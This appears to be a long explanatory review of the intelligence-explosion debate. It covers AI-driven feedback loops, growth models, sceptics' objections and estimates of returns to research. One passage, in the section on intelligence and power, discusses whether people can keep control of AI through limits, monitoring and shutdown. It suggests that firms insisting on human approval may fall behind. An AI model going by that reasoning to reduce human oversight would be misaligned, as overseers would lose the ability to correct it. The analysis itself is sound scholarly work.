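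The table shows estimates of how far each process could go before reaching physical limits. Recently, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one jump in ability the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship continued, software improvements alone could produce about four more such jumps. The full-stack figure assumes that all the energy comes from Earth, and capturing the sun's whole output would multiply it by about another billion.

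The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. They come from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which gives only qualitative reasons for them and relies on mathematics its authors' colleagues had not yet published. The evidence for chips is stronger than for software in one respect. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a smaller gain from adding only AI researchers, without more laboratories and equipment, but think more than one doubling is still likely.

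They describe three ways events could unfold. In a gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology alone can sustain an acceleration, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024 and then speeds up. In a bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion stops after about a thousandfold improvement, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. In a rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster. Strategists have paid less attention to the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which significantly superhuman AI would arrive only after long delays and much construction.

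### How weak loops add up

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research makes software 1.5 times as efficient and chips 1.4 times as powerful (returns of about 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips). Each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, so it takes longer unless the number of AI researchers at least doubles. Better software alone gives a laboratory only 1.5 times as many researchers, and better chips alone only 1.4 times as many. Together they give it about 2.1 times as many, so the next doubling takes less time.

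If the first doubling takes a year in each case, ten doublings take about 50 years with software alone, 80 years with chips alone and eight years with both. Even with both, the acceleration is gentle, and the eleventh doubling would still take about seven months. The real process would start more slowly, because the calculation leaves out the months that factories need to replace the old chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for this kind of combined acceleration. In its model, progress or automation in one research field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

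Cunningham and colleagues show how to calculate the strength of an economic loop. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises output by 0.5 per cent, that spending on chips rises in proportion to output, and that 1 per cent more chips improves AI by 0.4 per cent. The loop's strength is the product of these elasticities, 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. On its own, this loop would soon fade out. But if the software loop had a strength of 0.85 on the same scale, the total would be 1.05, just over the threshold of 1. Extra chips for experiments and for running AI researchers would create another loop and add to the total.

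"Output" in this calculation can mean world income or the revenue of one AI company. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the company version of the loop is already operating. This loop could speed up AI progress long before economic statistics showed anything unusual. The economy-wide version would be slower, because other industries have to adopt AI and raise their output before they can buy much more AI.

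The loops can be strong when combined. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Ord argues that models of this kind make singular growth look easier to achieve than it is. Even so, the simulation makes the fast and gradual views harder to separate, because a small contribution from the rest of the economy could push the software loop over the threshold.

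A related model, *GATE* (2025), follows the same loop from AI to output to investment and includes the extra cost of expanding quickly. Investors in the model have to weigh this cost against future returns, so they can't double the stock of chips overnight just because more chips would be profitable.

### What long-run growth suggests

Feedback between ideas and output may have happened before. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that larger populations have more ideas and that better technology feeds larger populations. If so, population should grow faster as it gets larger, and Kremer found that it did for most of history, until the later twentieth century. His proposal offers an explanation for the curve that von Foerster fitted in 1960, which shows the same pattern.

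Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans reconnected them, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. The order fits the theory very well, although there are only five cases and the regions differed in much more than population.

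Hanson sees the record of economic growth as a series of steady eras with sudden changes between them. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another change of the same size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version of his forecast, in which the change comes in the next few centuries and takes roughly a decade.

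In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve, with random variation, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his central projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. He did not treat this as a literal forecast, and growth over the last half-century has been slower than the curve predicts.

The data are too poor to show whether Hanson's steady eras or Roodman's continuous curve better describes economic history. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that many figures for early populations are little better than guesses. The reliable data mostly cover the Industrial Revolution and the period since, in which growth accelerated once and then stayed fairly steady. The distinction matters for prediction because 10,000 years of continuous acceleration would suggest further acceleration by default,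 whereas two or three revolutions would show only that revolutions are possible.

The theory behind Kremer's model is more useful for thinking about AI than the curve itself. The old feedback loop weakened when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced many more people to have ideas. AI could restore the link, because a company could spend extra income on chips to run more AI scientists.

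In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explain why AI automation could have such a large effect on economic growth. Doubling the number of workers, machines and factories should roughly double output. If the larger workforce also discovers better technology, output more than doubles. The slow growth of the human workforce currently limits this process, but investment could increase an AI workforce as quickly as it increases machinery.

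### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

Many economists doubt that automating most work would have such dramatic effects. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however quickly everything else gets better. Charles Jones makes the same argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he calls these tasks weak links.

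Suppose a product requires ten one-hour tasks, and AI can do nine of them but people must do the tenth. If AI makes the nine tasks ten times as fast, the product takes 1.9 hours instead of ten, and the same workforce can make 5.3 times as much. A hundredfold speedup raises output to 9.2 times the original level, and a thousandfold speedup raises it to 9.9 times. Output cannot exceed ten times the original level as long as the last task takes an hour.

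If AI's speed at the nine tasks increases tenfold each decade, output grows by about 18 per cent a year in the first decade, 6 per cent in the second and less than 1 per cent in the third. A narrower improvement would do much less. If a task makes up only 2 per cent of the work, making it free raises output by about 2 per cent.

The example assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. The limit is weaker where people can substitute one task for another, as when a company replaces site visits with video calls. One of the main disputes is therefore how easily the economy can make such substitutions.

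The economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence of such an acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if fast-improving information technology could easily replace other goods, people would spend a rising share of their income on it as it got cheaper. If it couldn't, the share would fall, as happened with food when farms became more productive. He also expected that if machines could easily replace workers, the owners of capital would receive a growing share of income, productivity growth would accelerate and the stock of capital would grow faster than output.

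Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of his tests showed no sign of one approaching. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock had risen, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away.

His data come from before the present wave of AI, and the tests might give little warning even with newer data. In the example with ten tasks, the nine that AI can do take up 90 per cent of the work at first, 47 per cent after a tenfold improvement and 8 per cent after a hundredfold one. Their share falls because they have become so cheap. The test would appear to fail even if AI were about to learn the tenth task, which would remove the limit.

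A limit on output can also be very high. If people had to do only 1 per cent of the work, output could still rise nearly a hundredfold. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as about ten times today's rate, or 30 per cent a year, and an economy growing that fast would take more than 17 years to expand a hundredfold. The limit also doubles each time AI takes over half of the remaining tasks, which is why Aghion and his co-authors found that steady automation could support steady growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

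Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour across the economy, but that high confidence was unwarranted. They were especially unsure how severely governments would regulate AI, how much physical inputs would limit production and how quickly automation would proceed. Regulation could create a weak link even where the technology had none. If the law reserved one of the ten tasks for people, the tenfold limit would remain however capable AI became.

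## The case that no explosion will occur

Sceptics reject the intelligence explosion for different reasons. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the belief that sceptics oppose into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, the resulting loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. Some sceptics deny that AI can do all of AI research. Others deny that each round of the loop gains more than it loses. Still others deny that greater intelligence brings matching power over the world, a position compatible with an explosion inside the laboratories.

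The arguments also differ in how much they rule out. Several give strong reasons to doubt that an AI will improve without limit or become godlike overnight, but only weak reasons to doubt that one will make ten years of progress in a single year.

### Whether AI can do all of AI research

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, writes in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that he doesn't expect a fast takeoff, because friction uses up part of each gain. He cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about a system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Lambert still accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. He calls today's coding assistants superhuman and expects them to bring a year or more of rapid progress.

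A related worry is that automated researchers would improve the wrong thing. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Cindy Wu, a critic of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, similarly argued that an AI can raise a score, but somebody has to define it first. She thinks most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague aims into targets that a machine can't game.

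Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research has many targets a machine can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that improvements on one target often carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked for general text and images.

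Wu also objected that the hard part is producing the data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared the training data and model designs that researchers published between 2019 and 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and artificially generated text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in any other field, so an AI that could replace them could presumably do it too.

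Patel successfully rebuts the claim that AI research lacks checkable targets. He is less convincing about judgement, because somebody still has to notice when a higher score no longer means a better model. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't edit his videos. He expects AI that is disproportionately good at machine-learning research to close such gaps, which is the step Reed disputes.

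One claim of this kind has since become outdated. In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 reply to a forecast of rapid automation, Lambert wrote that he saw no signs of language models following the path of AlphaGo, which became far stronger than any human at Go through practice in that one narrow domain. By late 2026 models had done something similar in mathematics, and even sceptics now speak of narrow superintelligence.

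A permanent need for people would not rule out every kind of explosion. If AI did nine tenths of the research almost instantly, progress would stop accelerating at about ten times the present pace, but that would still fit ten years of progress into one.

### Thorstad's five reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to assume that AI will reach roughly human-level intelligence, but he denies that its intelligence would then keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He points out that even exponential growth may be too slow for what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion, since an intelligence that doubled every two years would need 20 years to grow a thousandfold.

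**The burden of proof.** Growth like this would be extraordinary, so Thorstad asks its defenders for extraordinary evidence, not just an argument that nothing rules it out. This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. It has less force against the prediction that a huge new research workforce would make progress several times faster for a while. The burden of proof also determines only which view to hold by default, and measurements of the feedback loop can change the answer in either direction.

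**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

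The best reply is that an AI workforce could grow faster than the difficulty of research, which can rise slowly, as it did in Thorstad's own example of chips. Research effort there rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the research workforce, as it could at an AI company, progress would have sped up dramatically. The drug figures look much worse for this reply, so the argument depends on which field AI research resembles.

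Thorstad partly concedes this point. He writes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He is concerned about small losses that compound over many rounds of improvement. These losses count more heavily against a very large explosion than against a modest one.

Thorstad expects AI research to have bottlenecks, and a single step in software or hardware that was hard to improve would slow the whole cycle of self-improvement. Algorithms might already be close to the best possible, and new hardware needs mines, factories and power stations that nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

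The point about hardware is a good argument against an instant explosion, but the point about software looks weaker now. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, so the algorithms of that year were nowhere near the limit, although the fall doesn't show how much room is left. A bottleneck can also be temporary if researchers find a way around it. Thorstad's argument is too general to show whether they could do so without more chips, which is a serious question.

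**Physical limits.** The long growth in the number of transistors that fit on a chip is nearing its end. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly produces too much heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad takes this as a warning that AI will also run into shortages and the laws of physics.

Growth will surely reach a limit at some point, so this argument rules out unbounded growth. But few people defend unbounded growth, and a software explosion wouldn't need smaller transistors. Eth and Davidson's comparison with the human brain suggested that training could become at least a hundred times as efficient. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity, so it could accelerate for a long time even if it can't become infinite.

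**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If the same holds for intelligence generally, intelligence could grow exponentially only if its inputs grew faster than exponentially.

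This is his most interesting argument, but it depends heavily on the scale used to measure intelligence. In the Elo system used for chess and Go, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. A steady rise in Elo is therefore linear in rating but exponential in the score ratio, and neither is obviously the right scale for intelligence.

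Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet done so. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provided one in 2025. It measured the length of the software tasks that models could complete, using the time each task takes a skilled person, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months, or more than tripled each year. Effective compute was growing perhaps tenfold a year, so task length grew roughly as the square root of effective compute. Thorstad was right that performance grows more slowly than the inputs, but wrong that exponential inputs bring linear gains at best.

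Performance that lags behind its inputs doesn't necessarily stop the loop, either, because more efficient algorithms still let a company run more AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains in capability. If he is right, Thorstad's argument recovers much of its strength, because a company would need cleverer researchers and not just more of them.

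### Where Chalmers and Bostrom fall short

Thorstad also argues that the two best-known philosophical defences of an explosion fail to meet the burden of proof. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person.

Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. It is also far from obvious that Turing's advantage in design was small.

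Chalmers could reply that he gave the example only as an illustration, and that his argument works for any ability that helps to create more of itself. That reply would resolve the confusion over intelligence but not the lack of evidence, so Thorstad's criticism succeeds on the second point. Chalmers is left with the conditional claim that an explosion follows if returns stay proportionate.

Thorstad finds three of Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy progress around the human level plausible but limited. People could give an AI more to read, give it better hardware, or simplify the first computer copy of a human brain. Each of these steps would bring some quick gains, but none gives any reason to expect the gains to continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight might be enough, or that an AI might start improving rapidly once its general reasoning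 became good enough. Thorstad says these suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

Thorstad's last criticism is of a calculation by Bostrom, who supposed that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Bostrom inferred that each unit of progress becomes easier in proportion to the intelligence already reached. In the resulting model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, since chip research needed 18 times as much by the end, and that chip capacity isn't intelligence.

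Correcting for rising effort makes little difference, because Bostrom's equation counts effort per unit of progress, not per doubling. Over 21 doublings, transistor counts rose about two-millionfold while the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. These figures lower p in the equation from 2 to about 1.8, still far above the threshold of 1. Thorstad's stronger objection is that chip capacity isn't intelligence. If intelligence rose only linearly while capacity rose exponentially, each added unit of intelligence took more effort, and Bostrom's equation gives no explosion.

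### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

While Thorstad argues mostly from general patterns of growth, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues from data on current AI. He grants that AI already helps to improve itself and that superhuman AI exists in narrow domains. But he thinks real research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that developers need exponentially more resources just to keep up the present pace. The gains from better AI might therefore all go toward preventing a slowdown rather than speeding up progress. He estimates from the best current data that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

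Naam refers to the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate leaves a much smaller gap. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, the loop can sustain an acceleration only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. At that rate, ten points make research about 2.4 times as productive, but the model requires about four times.

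On this measure, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, so their figure doesn't refute Naam's. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold in September 2026. But the loop appears to be getting stronger, so an estimate of its present strength is weak evidence of whether it will cross the threshold later. Naam claims only that he sees no evidence of a sudden explosion "anytime soon". He expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of other technologies, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

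He also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but that claim is now in doubt. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence shortly before its stock market launch. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) offers another explanation for the speedup. Each company's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later, and a one-off gain from a new training method wouldn't be evidence of a feedback loop.

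Naam's more recent *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes in ordinary work at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends predict. At an 80 per cent success rate, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Those in *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 forecast of rapid automation, were more than 100 times too long for both.

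This is good evidence against reading benchmark results as a direct measure of what AI can do in a laboratory, but weaker evidence against an eventual explosion. If task lengths in real work doubled every seven months, as they did in METR's original tests, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about three years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. The delay could be far longer if the gap keeps widening, and four months of data is too little to tell whether it will.

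### Whether intelligence brings power over the world

The remaining arguments concern what a very intelligent machine could do. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made an early one in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence works only in combination with a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive for long. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely have exceptional effects on the world, and most of what any person can do comes from tools and knowledge that civilisation built up over thousands of years. No human could design a human-level AI alone, so Chollet saw no reason to think one AI could design a better one alone.

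He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries produce better instruments for making more discoveries. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, despite exponential growth in the number of scientists and the money they spend.

Later progress has weakened some of Chollet's argument. Developers have since trained models on a large part of the written culture that he thought an isolated machine would lack, and a single such model can program, prove theorems and write in dozens of languages. His claim that intelligence is specialised gave little reason to expect that breadth. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test it. Language models did very badly on the puzzles until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 solved between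 76 and 88 per cent of a test set, depending on how much computing power it used, and harder versions of the puzzles followed.

Chollet's point about civilisation holds up better, but it applies only to a machine working alone. Those who argue for a software explosion now imagine millions of AI researchers inside a company, with access to its code, its chips and everything its staff have learned. These AIs would have the kind of environment Chollet says intelligence needs, and that environment is already digital. His comparison with science has the same weakness as Thorstad's pond analogy, because scientific discoveries never automatically produced more scientists.

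The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument about the outside world in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electric motors took about 40 years to bring factories large gains in productivity, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used American system for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

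The argument about diffusion is convincing for hospitals and factories. It applies much less to the AI companies, which can put a new model to work on their own research within days, without anyone else's permission. Anthropic's figures for AI-written code already show much faster adoption there than we would expect from the history of electricity. Slow diffusion could therefore postpone an economic transformation for decades without preventing a software explosion. It would do more to slow an explosion that depended on revenue from the wider economy.

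Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. People have always used tools to increase their power. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They expect people to keep control by limiting what AI systems may do, monitoring them and building in ways to shut them down.

Keeping people in control works as long as they improve the results. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, strong players with computers could beat computers alone, but by most accounts human advice is now more likely to hurt a chess program's play than to improve it. If AI research went the same way, a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would fall behind one that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that control doesn't automatically pass to the most intelligent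 system, but not that people will keep it. They could answer that governments can require every company to keep human oversight, but their case then rests partly on a political choice that nobody has yet made.

Physical production also causes delays. George Hotz, a programmer whose company makes driver-assistance hardware, complains in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that people who expect a fast takeoff have never had to deal with suppliers who send the wrong part, or with devices that fail after 20 minutes. It takes three months to make a chip and three weeks to ship goods from China, and smarter machines don't make the ship go faster. These delays are good reasons to reject a takeoff in days, but they matter much less over several years. Hotz himself thinks machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

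The economist John Quiggin, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), contrasts a future in which AI takes over the economy with one in which it transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves others largely unaffected. He finds the second somewhat more plausible at present but says that no one can tell for sure.

Even without an explosion, AI may still become extremely capable. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this is the right debate for AI safety. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog and calls himself agnostic about it, wrote in his introduction that AI was already superhuman in many respects, and he thought the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion.

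## Do returns to AI research outrun diminishing returns?

Thorstad expects the difficulty of AI research to grow faster than AI can increase the supply of researchers. Eth and Davidson think the supply may well grow faster. Both views amount to guesses about the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, if r is above 1, progress at a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating.

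### Where the threshold comes from

The model is older than the present debate about AI. Charles Jones proposed it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to explain how research raises productivity across an economy, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming, medicine and software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write his equation as

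growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the efficiency of the technology, I is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them are pursuing the same ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless research effort rises to make up for it.

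With a fixed human workforce, growth slows down whenever β is above zero. AI changes this because better algorithms also enlarge the workforce. A company with a fixed amount of computing power, Z, can run a number of AI researchers proportional to Z × A. Substituting Z × A for I gives

growth rate of A = θ × Z^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. The earlier example of an automated laboratory left out duplicated work, so λ was 1. In that example, r was about 1.7 when each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the one before, 1 when it took twice as much, and 0.63 when it took three times as much.

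Multiplying both sides by A gives the basic growth law with p = 1 + λ − β, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. So p is above 1 exactly when r is. Papers use the letter r for both quantities, which causes confusion because their values usually differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 but p is 1.2.

Suppose efficiency starts growing at a rate of 0.69 a year, which would double it every year if the rate never changed. The table shows what happens for different values of p.

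| p | Each doubling compared with the one before | Years to 3 doublings | Years to 10 doublings | Years to 20 doublings | Runaway to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 3.3 | 14 | 43 | Never |
| 1.0 | The same | 3 | 10 | 20 | Never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.7 | 7.2 | 11 | After about 14 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 | After about 3 years |

The runaway date is 1 ÷ ((p − 1) × 0.69) years from the start, so it is much sooner when p is higher. When p is just above the threshold, progress speeds up only slowly for a long time. Progress takes 13 years to become ten times as fast at p = 1.1, compared with about two and a half years at p = 1.5.

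The cases on either side of the threshold also look alike at first. After three doublings, p = 0.9 and p = 1.1 are only about seven months apart. Researchers who disagree about whether algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year are unlikely to distinguish such cases by watching the curve. They have to estimate r from the relationship between research effort and results.

### What past research suggests

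The simplest way to estimate r uses only two growth rates. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the added effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, including Jones, applied Jones's equation to the United States economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured the results of research by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27, and Bloom's own method, which assumes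 no duplicated work, gives 0.32. At 0.32, doubling cumulative research raises productivity by only 25 per cent. If AI research were like that, automating it would bring a burst of progress that soon slowed. Thorstad's figures for chips, by contrast, imply an r of about 5.

The figure for the whole economy is less certain than it looks. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the equation with random variation to the same data, they got a similar r of about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that the data contain little information about whether one caused the other. For estimating λ and β separately, 66 years of data were worth about three independent observations. Any good reasons to believe that more researchers made America more productive have to come from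 other evidence. Figures for AI have the same weakness and cover a much shorter period.

Better measurements exist for computer chess, where the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, have tracked its playing strength in detail. A gain of roughly 100 Elo points is equivalent to doubling the program's computing power. Erdil and colleagues used this conversion to estimate how Stockfish's algorithmic efficiency has improved since 2013. Their estimate of r for chess, 0.83, is much higher than the estimate for the economy but still below the threshold.

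Estimates for AI itself tend to be higher again. Eth and Davidson divided the speed of software progress in several fields by the growth in research effort. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later produced an estimate for computer vision, and so did Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also made one for language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, brings these estimates together:

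| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several fields of software | None given | 1 to 4 | Eth and Davidson |

Taken at face value, the figures for AI point towards acceleration, and the whole range for language models is above the threshold. If they are right, Bloom's figure for the economy is a poor guide to AI.

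### Why the inputs are hard to trust

Ho and Whitfill don't much trust their own figures. They measured research effort on language models by counting papers about them, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea came largely from computer vision. Counting every computer vision paper would overstate the effort, since most of them contributed nothing to language models.

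They also measured research effort at a single company, OpenAI. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, and found that research effort grew a little more than threefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. The resulting r is about 0.96, which is roughly half the estimate from counting papers and falls below the threshold instead of above it.

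The company figure is also biased, because it leaves out research elsewhere that OpenAI builds on. Effort in universities has probably grown more slowly than effort at OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a general problem with young fields, where a narrow measure of effort starts from almost nothing and grows much faster than a broad one. It isn't obvious how broad the measure should be.

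Results are also hard to measure. For most kinds of AI, researchers have only an average rate of progress over several years and must assume that progress was steady. The arrival of models that reason at length may have made that assumption false.

Even perfect data might not settle the question, because Jones's equation describes economies in which effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software explosion, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

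Chan and colleagues' estimate of 1.40 for λ is suspiciously high. It conflicts with a review of many economic studies, cited by Erdil and colleagues, that found fairly strong losses from duplicated work. The data determine the ratio of λ to β better than either exponent alone, but this helps defend the estimates only if they use the right measure of research effort. The ratio also overstates what AI researchers could achieve if they lacked computing power for experiments.

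Reasonable people can get estimates of r above or below 1 from the same history, depending on what they count as research, so none of this shows that r is below 1.

### What Cunningham and colleagues measure instead

The derivation of the threshold treated better AI as a larger number of researchers. In practice, nobody knows how many extra researchers a more intelligent AI is worth. Cunningham and colleagues get around this by asking how much more research a company does when its AI improves, for whatever reason. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

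returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

As with the economic loop described earlier, the terms are elasticities that multiply together.

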